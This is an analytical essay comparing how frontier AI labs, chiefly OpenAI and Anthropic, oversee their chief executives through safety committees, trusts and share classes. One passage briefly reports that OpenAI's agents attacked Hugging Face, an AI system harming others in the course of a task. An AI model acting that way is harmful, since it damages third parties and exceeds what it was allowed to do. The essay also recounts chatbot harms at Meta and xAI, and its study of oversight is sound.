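OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, soon after breaking up its superalignment team, which had worked on how humans could control AI systems more capable than themselves. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products," according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024).

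Altman led the new committee. The other directors on it were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chaired the board. Several OpenAI technical and policy experts were also members. The committee's first task was to review the company's safety processes over 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore reviewing processes he was responsible for as CEO, and as a board member he would then help decide what to do about them.

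In September the committee recommended independent oversight, and Altman left the committee. This is slight evidence that a committee can recommend something a CEO might dislike even when he sits on it. But OpenAI was under heavy criticism at the time, and Altman kept his job, his board seat and his authority over releases.

| Date | Members | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman, with several OpenAI experts | Recommending changes to the full board |
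| September 2024 | Zico Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Seligman | Delaying a release until OpenAI addresses safety concerns |
| October 2025 | Four directors, with Kolter still as chair | Requiring safeguards, up to halting a release |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | No announced change |

TIME reports that the committee's other insiders, Taylor and the in-house experts, left along with Altman. OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with the company's safety and security teams, which could partly make up for losing them. But staff who attend as guests have no right to see the committee's papers and do not hear the members' private discussions.

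D'Angelo was the only member of the new committee who had been on the board when it dismissed Altman. The others were co-opted in the sense that they joined under a CEO who had made a cooperative board a condition of his return. The studies of co-option suggest that who selected a director matters more than when the director joined, and OpenAI has published little about who selected these directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the directors appointed after the crisis lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Kolter, a professor of machine learning, brought some technical expertise when he joined in August 2024.

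Toner and McCauley did not think independence was enough. The month OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee, they published an article, quoted by TIME, arguing that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable."

### The conditions of the attorneys general

OpenAI came under a new form of external oversight in October 2025, when it made a list of commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. In return, they agreed not to object to OpenAI turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC).

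The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems." It can do this even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so members can act when they think those thresholds are too weak.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and its chair, Kolter, "will not be a director on the PBC Board." He can still attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors get. His role is much like that of the non-voting observer described earlier, except that he also leads a committee that can stop a release.

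Most other foundation directors also sat on the company's board. The memorandum required that, within a year, at least one director besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the total as at least two directors, including the chair. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

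Under the conditions, Altman cannot chair the SSC because he sits on the company's board. He also cannot join the company's committees on audit and risk, pay, or nominations, which must consist entirely of independent directors. But nothing in the California memorandum bars him from being an ordinary member of the SSC. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not mention changes to who sits on it. Altman's absence from the SSC still depends on the choice OpenAI made in 2024.

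Keeping Altman off the company's nominating committee follows the kind of rule that Guo and Masulis found useful. But the foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and Altman has a vote on that board. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he would be able to fire himself if he stepped out of line. After resisting the question, Altman answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." The exchange was partly for show, since Altman has one vote among many, but it is still odd that the CEO helps choose the people who can dismiss him.

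### Who decides on a release

Altman, or someone designated in his place, still makes the ordinary decision on a release, and the SSC can then intervene, as Stokel-Walker describes.

It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. Under the California memorandum, a contract between the foundation and the company gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If every major release needs the committee's approval, the committee can wait until it has enough information, and Altman has a reason to provide that information quickly. If the committee can only object, the release goes ahead unless the members act in time. OpenAI has not published the contract, and Not For Private Gain complains that outsiders therefore do not know which approval rights the committee has in practice.

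Early opinions of the arrangement varied. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. The critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory," because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Citing the confidentiality of the committee's work, Kolter would not say at the time whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, according to O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025).

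In May 2026 Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay of models, according to Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Not For Private Gain adds, from the court transcript, that the committee had often caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

So a committee that excluded the CEO did use its power, which partly answers Weissman's objection. The informal delays suggest that the members noticed gaps in what they had received, even without Altman on the committee. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed or for how long. The lack of resistance could mean that Altman accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything he strongly opposed.

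The SSC has few people to help it find such gaps. Under the memorandum, the company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that either the foundation or the committee had dedicated staff for overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety," and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about research staff, so his words may overstate how sharply he divides the work between them. But if the foundation's directors see their main job as giving away money, they are unlikely to demand many staff for oversight.

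### The preparedness team and a new overseer

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for different risks who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

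The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cyberattacks. They disagree about whether that amounts to breaking up the team. The dispute matters to the SSC because it affects who can tell the committee about a model's combined risk. Constantin writes that no single team now has the whole picture. If that is right, an executive is the first person who can put it together, and the committee may hear one summary where it could once have heard from the people who compared the risks. If OpenAI is right, little has changed. In either case, specialists with clear responsibility for their subjects might answer questions about them better.

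The written rules were also out of date. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs these assessments, since April 2025. The framework still did not mention the SSC's most important power, which was to require safeguards or stop a release, so staff who relied on it would not have learned that the committee had the final say.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. He had led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He is an observer on the company's board rather than a member, so his appointment also appears to meet the condition that a second foundation director stay off that board. The two directors who joined that July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that Not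 For Private Gain describes as significant OpenAI customers.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these were rough personal estimates. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

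Christiano's appointment weakens the argument that the committee needs Altman's knowledge. He can judge the design of a safety test, probably better than Altman can, although he still depends on the company to learn what its newest models do. He is less of an outsider than a typical independent director because he once worked for OpenAI, but someone without that experience would find it hard to acquire the same expertise.

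### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate.

The three gave separate accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access to the account for recruiting, and said she had asked the IT department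 to remove that access. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information to the press and wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, and keep its promise to admit outside auditors.

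OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust," after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but has not disclosed the details. A company that holds dangerous and valuable secrets does need to enforce rules on sharing them, including for employees who work on safety.

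Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and the answer may differ for each of the three. The case matters to the SSC either way. Balesni wrote that he had coordinated his work with board members and senior executives. He and his colleagues had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but said OpenAI never raised this with them. If other employees conclude that contact with directors or outside evaluators could get them fired, the committee will hear less from people outside management. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules, even if it was right to dismiss all three.

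Not For Private Gain reports significant turnover among OpenAI's other safety staff, and notes that the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. Such turnover can leave the committee with fewer experienced people to question.

The SSC has had almost no visible role in these disputes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. ABC News reported the company's reply to the researchers' letter, but none from the committee. The members may have acted in private, and confidentiality is normal in an employment dispute. They could also resolve more of the dispute than any outsider, because they could ask to see the evidence against the three and interview them without Altman or the head of safety present.

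### Whether the seat or the leverage mattered more

OpenAI's overseers have found it hard to control Altman. This may be because his seat on the board weakened them, or because they could not overrule him as long as staff and investors took his side, whether or not he was on the board.

Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 owed more to pressure from staff and investors than to his board seat. The seat raised the number of votes needed to dismiss him but did not prevent his dismissal, and he would have remained dismissed if staff and investors had accepted the decision. If he had never had a seat, the outside directors could have acted earlier and with fewer votes, but Microsoft could still have offered him a job and employees could still have protested.

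Altman's board seat may have indirectly weakened the directors' position, because it gave them a reason to act secretly and hastily. They had no public case ready when Shear and the staff wanted to know what Altman had done. A longer inquiry might have won over some of them, but probably not enough, since Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone and still concluded that the company would not survive without Altman's return.

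Investors can also press for changes to the structure of oversight, even without a dispute over the CEO. TIME cites a Reuters report from September 2024 that OpenAI's fundraising might depend on changing its corporate structure. OpenAI needed the attorneys general's consent to restructure, so they could provide some of the counterweight that the 2023 board had lacked. They used their position to protect the SSC's powers but did not challenge Altman's seats on the two main boards. They could bargain with OpenAI because they did not depend on its staff or investors.

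Unlike dismissing the CEO, briefly delaying a release does not threaten employees' jobs or the company's survival. Altman would therefore find it harder to rally people against a delay, and the committee's members have more to gain from discussing the evidence without him. Kolter's testimony is consistent with this. But nobody can tell whether his committee would have acted differently with Altman on it, because the earlier version, which included him, had no power to delay anything. The known delays may also have been too short, or cost OpenAI too little, to provoke resistance. OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock-market listing in 2027 or sooner, and a halt of several months just before it would give staff and investors much more reason to side with the CEO.

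## Anthropic and the labs under founder or parent control

Nobody has publicly tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, so Anthropic's overseers have not been tested as OpenAI's directors were in 2023. Outsiders have to judge them by the company's documents and by how it handled three disputes in 2026, none of which seems to have threatened Amodei's job. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have simpler structures, each under an ordinary company board with no trust or nonprofit parent.

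### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the day after the company priced them at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the company has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. The table is based on the description in Anthropic's prospectus.

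| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |

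Classes T, F and E give their holders votes but no share of the company's profits or value.

loops explained that before the listing, holders of common shares elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected a third director, Yasmin Razavi. Shareholders now fill all three seats by general vote. If the founders vote together, outside investors cannot elect any director.

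The founders hold this power jointly. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. He also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable agreements filed with the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Elon Musk needs nobody's agreement at SpaceX, but if the Anthropic founders' company decided by a simple majority of its members, Amodei and his sister would need two of the other five to agree with them.

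The founders' votes could still help Amodei in a dispute. In 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Altman both as CEO and from the board. Anthropic's directors could dismiss Amodei as CEO, but the founders could keep electing him to the board, where he could argue for his reinstatement.

### One empty seat

One of the trust's board seats was vacant for months before the listing. Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. The trust had elected three of the six remaining directors, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The others were the two Amodeis and Razavi.

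Loops found that the CEO could break a tie on the board, but expected Anthropic to change its certificate again before the listing. Anthropic did file a new charter in October. Neither the summary of voting rights on the prospectus's cover nor Sharma's and Reuters' accounts of the new rules mention a tie-break, so it is unconfirmed whether the CEO still has that power.

A tie-breaking vote would help Amodei only with proposals he supports. Suppose management asks the board to approve a release and the vote is three to three. The proposal fails unless Amodei can break the tie. If the trust's three directors instead propose to stop a release, a tie defeats their proposal whether or not he has that vote. The effect of a tie-breaking vote therefore depends on whether a release needs the board's approval or goes ahead unless the board objects.

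The outcome of a vote on Amodei's job would depend on which directors attended. Under Delaware's default rules, a board can act only if a majority of all its directors are present, which means four at Anthropic. A proposal then needs the votes of a majority of those present. A company can set stricter rules. The table applies the default rules to a case in which every director elected by the trust wants to dismiss Amodei and no other director does.

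| Trust's fourth seat | Directors present | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant | All six | 4 | Fails by one vote |
| Vacant | Five, without Amodei | 3 | Passes |
| Vacant | Only the trust's three | None possible | Too few directors to hold a vote |
| Filled | All seven | 4 | Passes |
| Filled | Only the trust's four | 3 | Passes |

With the seat vacant, Amodei's place on the board could matter more than his vote, because he could save his job just by staying in the meeting. Even if his conflict of interest stopped him from voting, he would count as present, and the other directors would still need four votes to remove him. A director normally has a right to attend board meetings, so his colleagues might not be able to make him leave.

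The trustees can remove this obstacle by electing a fourth director. But Sharma notes that the new charter attaches extra approval requirements to one of the trust's seats. If those requirements let someone else reject the trust's candidate, the trustees fully control only three of the seven seats.

### Committees with and without the family

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. So Amodei, the chief executive, was not a member, although he may attend as a guest.

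Like OpenAI's SSC, the committee consists of directors who do not work for the lab. But Sharma describes its job only as helping to oversee the safety and security of models, whereas the SSC can halt a release. The committee also has only two members, so there is no majority if they disagree, and only one person is left if the other has a conflict of interest. Narasimhan has useful experience of how a company tests a dangerous product before selling it, but neither member is an AI researcher. They would probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to tell them whether a test was well designed.

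The nominating committee is different because Anthropic uses its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on it. The research on CEOs who help choose directors gives some reason for concern, though she is the president, not the CEO. Her influence should matter most for the three seats that the trust doesn't fill. The founders can already decide those elections, so taking her off the committee would change little unless they also gave up some of their votes.

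She also chairs the full board. Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director, a role that usually includes running the sessions held without executives. If the directors needed to discuss Dario Amodei's conduct, Hastings would be the natural person to organise the discussion, because the chair is Amodei's sister and reports to him.

### Secrecy and founder influence

Critics complained for years that outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had described these provisions as a failsafe requiring very large majorities. It has also called the trust an experiment, and a company might reasonably want a way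 to end one that goes wrong.

AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported some of the thresholds. One way to change the trust under that older charter required, among other things, the support of a majority of the founders' voting shares. The founders therefore had a formal say over the trust's future well before the listing.

As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus. These documents answer much of the complaint about the rules, but they do not show what the trustees discuss or whether they have ever made management change a decision.

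The criticism has since shifted to what the rules allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that together with the employees they could overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back without a formal vote, whereas Anthropic's employees could both vote and threaten to leave. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the co-founders' special stock was meant to break ties on some corporate issues.

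Rijo found that employees who join a competitor lose that stock. This prevents a rival from acquiring votes in Anthropic by hiring its staff. It would do little to stop a walkout in support of Amodei, because the stock has no economic value.

Outside shareholders have little power to defend the trust. Sharma reports that to enforce its terms in court, a shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected before the listing, a tenth of the company would cost about $150 billion, or somewhat less because non-voting shares do not count. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement, so in a dispute with management, the trustees would probably have to defend the trust themselves.

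Anthropic argues that the founders' extra votes protect its mission from investors. Its prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Investor pressure is a real danger, as OpenAI's directors discovered. In June, before the plan for the founders' votes became public, Gioino's (2026) *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* reported a warning from Harvard Law about this danger.

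But shielding the founders from investors also shields them from one of the few groups that could help remove a bad CEO. The trust is supposed to fill that gap. According to Reuters, once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. That would slow any investor trying to change the board, whether hostile or well-meaning.

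### The trustees

In July, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, was joining the trust, which it described as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The trustees already included Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust.

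The trustees have had distinguished careers, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. It once had more safety expertise, because Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC, was one of the first five trustees. Trustees who mainly elect directors may not need to understand a test for deception, but they need that knowledge more when they have to approve a risk report.

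The fifth seat was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees who know they might later get a senior job at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who would hire them, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce this problem. German law imposes a similar wait on managers who want to join their company's supervisory board.

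Stubbs has a much weaker connection. He had helped Harvard obtain access to Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Buying a company's product for a university does not give someone a financial interest in the company, and the work may have taught him something about how people use the product.

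The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, which combines the two roles that Adams and Ferreira considered separating. A trustee who learns of a mistake while giving advice can use it when deciding whom to elect, so if Amodei cared a great deal about control, he would have a reason to tell the trustees less. But the trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to another company, so they do not depend on him to tell them about those actions.

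The trust has some opportunity to speak publicly. It wrote the closing commentary for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year. A separate report by the trust that Anthropic's managers did not edit or introduce would be a better place for criticism.

### Three disputes in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or release sufficiently capable models until it had adequate safeguards. The new version dropped the promise to stop even if other developers continued. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped training models.

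Under the policy's existing rules, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. Kaplan had become Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. If Anthropic followed its rules, two founders proposed the change, and a board that included the CEO and was chaired by his sister approved it. The trustees could give their opinion but could not directly block the change.

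The decision may still have been right, because the public may be no safer if a careful lab stops while careless ones continue. But the people who proposed dropping the promise were also the people a pause would have hurt. An outside committee with its own advisers could have reached the same conclusion, and its approval would have been more convincing.

The revised policy gave the trustees one new power, a veto over risk reports that rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks. The veto is important because much of the case for the revision rests on what rivals do. But somebody must first decide whether a report relies heavily on that argument, and if executives alone decide, they can avoid the veto by wording the report differently. Sharma asks who makes sure that Anthropic gets the approvals it needs before going ahead.

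The second dispute escalated in the same week. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline and threatened serious consequences. On 26 February Amodei published a refusal under his own name. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

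Amodei was the one who visibly acted. The directors may have fully supported him, and a board would normally discuss a conflict that could lose the company many customers. The trust could also have contributed, since Fontaine has spent his career on national security. But it is not clear what either body did, so the episode is better evidence about Amodei than about his overseers. It does suggest that they did not stop him from taking an expensive position on principle.

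The third dispute came from inside the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to AISN #81, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. It is to Anthropic's credit that a senior employee could say this publicly a few weeks before the company filed to sell its shares.

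Amodei proposed industry-wide commitments on the pace of development that month, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. That position matches the reasoning behind the February revision. It also limits what the trust could have done about Coxon's complaint, because the trustees can change Anthropic's directors but cannot make OpenAI or Google slow down. They could have asked to interview Coxon and find out whether colleagues who stayed agreed with him. No public response from the trust played a noticeable part in the debate.

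In all three cases the public heard mainly from Anthropic's executives and staff. Overseers often work privately, and a good board may settle a matter before outsiders hear of it. But the chair of OpenAI's SSC testified under oath that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and nothing comparable is known about Anthropic's board or trust.

### When the chief executive is the cautious one

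Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon raises the possibility that a CEO may be more cautious than his overseers. Amodei gave up government business and risked much more, and a director who cared mainly about revenue might have told him to accept the Pentagon's terms. Most arguments for keeping a CEO off an oversight body assume instead that he is keener than his overseers to release a model.

The formal models can represent such a CEO by giving him a negative bias. Suppose the right breadth of release is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the directors would choose 0.6 and the CEO 0.4. With the usual squared loss, both choices give a loss of 0.01. If releasing too widely does twice as much harm as releasing too narrowly, the loss from the directors' choice rises to 0.02 while the loss from the CEO's stays at 0.01, so the public would do better if he decided.

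This is a good reason to let a CEO delay a release without permission, which Amodei can already do, but a weaker reason to put him on the safety committee. If either the CEO or the committee can stop a release, the more cautious of the two prevails, whether or not the CEO is on the committee.

The main risk to a cautious CEO is that the directors may dismiss him for his caution. His seat on the main board gives him a vote and early warning of their discontent. At Anthropic the trust should protect him better, because its directors are supposed to care about the mission and investors cannot replace them. Anthropic's cash also helps protect him, because it makes a delay easier to absorb. Sharma recommends that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to keep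 about $117 billion from its share sales, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Even if a delay wiped out a whole quarter's revenue, far more than holding back one model would normally do, the loss would be about 7% of the combined cash.

The pressure to release models is greater in the longer term. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Rijo found that Google could tie some of its funding to revenue targets. A CEO who held back several models in a row would eventually have trouble paying for that computing power.

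Designing an oversight body around one person's character would also be a mistake. Anthropic relaxed its promise to pause in the same week that Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, so the same CEO can look strict about one risk and flexible about another. He will also have a successor, who may be less careful and would inherit any power the rules give the CEO over the overseers.

### Google DeepMind's search for independence

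Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, also wanted stronger outside control than Google would accept. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the lab's founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They proposed a nonprofit-like legal structure, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks.

Hassabis needed the agreement of the lab's owners and did not get it. He had no seat on Alphabet's board, but a seat would hardly have changed the outcome, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

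Google DeepMind has internal councils. Two of the lab's executives chair its Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab, leads a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The councils' members understand the technology and hear about problems early, but they work for the managers whose plans they review.

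In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the lab to end its ties with military organisations and create a new governance body to keep its technology away from military users. TIME reported in August that the signatories had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI.

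He may have changed his mind as the world changed. He may also have had little choice, because the head of a subsidiary who publicly opposes its parent's policy is unlikely to keep the job for long. Amodei could refuse the Pentagon partly because no parent company could overrule him. A cautious CEO whose lab has a parent may need the power to refuse an instruction more than a seat on the parent's board.

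### A safety board that Microsoft bypassed

Satya Nadella is both chief executive and chairman of Microsoft, but unlike Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, he owns only a tiny fraction of the shares. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors could dismiss him and expect the decision to stand.

Microsoft's best-documented AI safety dispute concerns its joint safety board with OpenAI, which the two companies had agreed would review major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine that used an early form of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it.

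Changing the joint board's membership would not have helped, because nobody had brought the test to the board. Murati described a similar failure at OpenAI, where a model nearly missed a review because someone said it did not need one. A technical control, such as keeping a model off public servers until the reviewers have signed off, would have helped more than another member.

### Founders who can outvote everyone

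Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

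Reuters also reported that Zuckerberg had complained to his managers that safety restrictions were making the chatbots boring. New Mexico's attorney general alleged in a January 2026 court filing that he had rejected limits his staff proposed for under-age users. Meta replied that the state was quoting documents selectively. If the allegations are right, the staff warned the CEO of the danger but had nobody to appeal to who could overrule him. Meta's directors could vote against Zuckerberg, but he could replace them at the next election.

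Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found that it would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to remove their clothes. CNN reported that Musk had earlier told staff he was unhappy with restrictions on Grok's images, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left around that time. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had produced.

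The company restricted the feature after regulators in several countries opened investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, though a board might have forced that change earlier. SpaceX bought xAI the next month, so SpaceX's directors were not responsible for the original decision, but Musk chairs their board and chooses its members. A founder with enough votes can also undo commitments such as public benefit corporation status, which xAI started with and, CNBC reported, gave up by May 2024.

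Moving the CEO off a committee would do little by itself at companies like these. A safety committee at Meta or SpaceX could hear evidence without the founder present, which might make the staff more candid. But its members would know he could replace them for acting on what they heard. They would need something he could not take away, such as fixed terms, a separate class of shares like the Anthropic trust's, or conditions a government can enforce.

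### What six companies can show

There are too few frontier labs to attribute differences in their records to their boards. Suppose the labs differed in only five ways, each a yes or no: whether a founder controls the votes, whether the lab has a parent company, whether its shares trade publicly, whether a trust or nonprofit elects directors, and whether the CEO sits on the safety committee. There would be 32 possible combinations, and six companies can fill at most six of them. The labs also differ in their products, customers, staff and relations with the US government.

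The main boards don't allow a comparison between CEOs with and without a vote, because all six have one. Hassabis is the closest to an exception, but he works for a CEO who has a vote.

The disputes are not comparable either, since one concerned surveillance, another sexual images and a third an unapproved test. Outsiders can count only the cases that came to light. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish more about their governance than xAI does, which gives critics more to find fault with.

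The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. If each of the six companies had worked on frontier models for five years without one, those 30 company-years would still be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a risk of almost 10% per company each year. For three companies with the same kind of board, the figure would be about 18%. A structure that halved the risk could easily have the same record as one that had no effect on it.

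Individual cases can still disprove general claims. The delays that OpenAI's SSC requested show that a committee can act without the CEO among its members. The Indian test of Bing shows that having a safety board does not guarantee a review, and DeepMind's failed negotiations show that the head of a lab does not always want less oversight than its owners do.

Changes within one company are more informative than differences between companies, because the CEO and much of the staff stay the same. If Anthropic's trust fills its fourth board seat, outsiders could check whether the board then delays more releases or demands more tests. But the models would also have changed, and a more dangerous model should lead to more delays under any board. To separate the new director's effect from that of the changed models, researchers would need to know which decisions reached the directors, what evidence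 they saw and how each voted.
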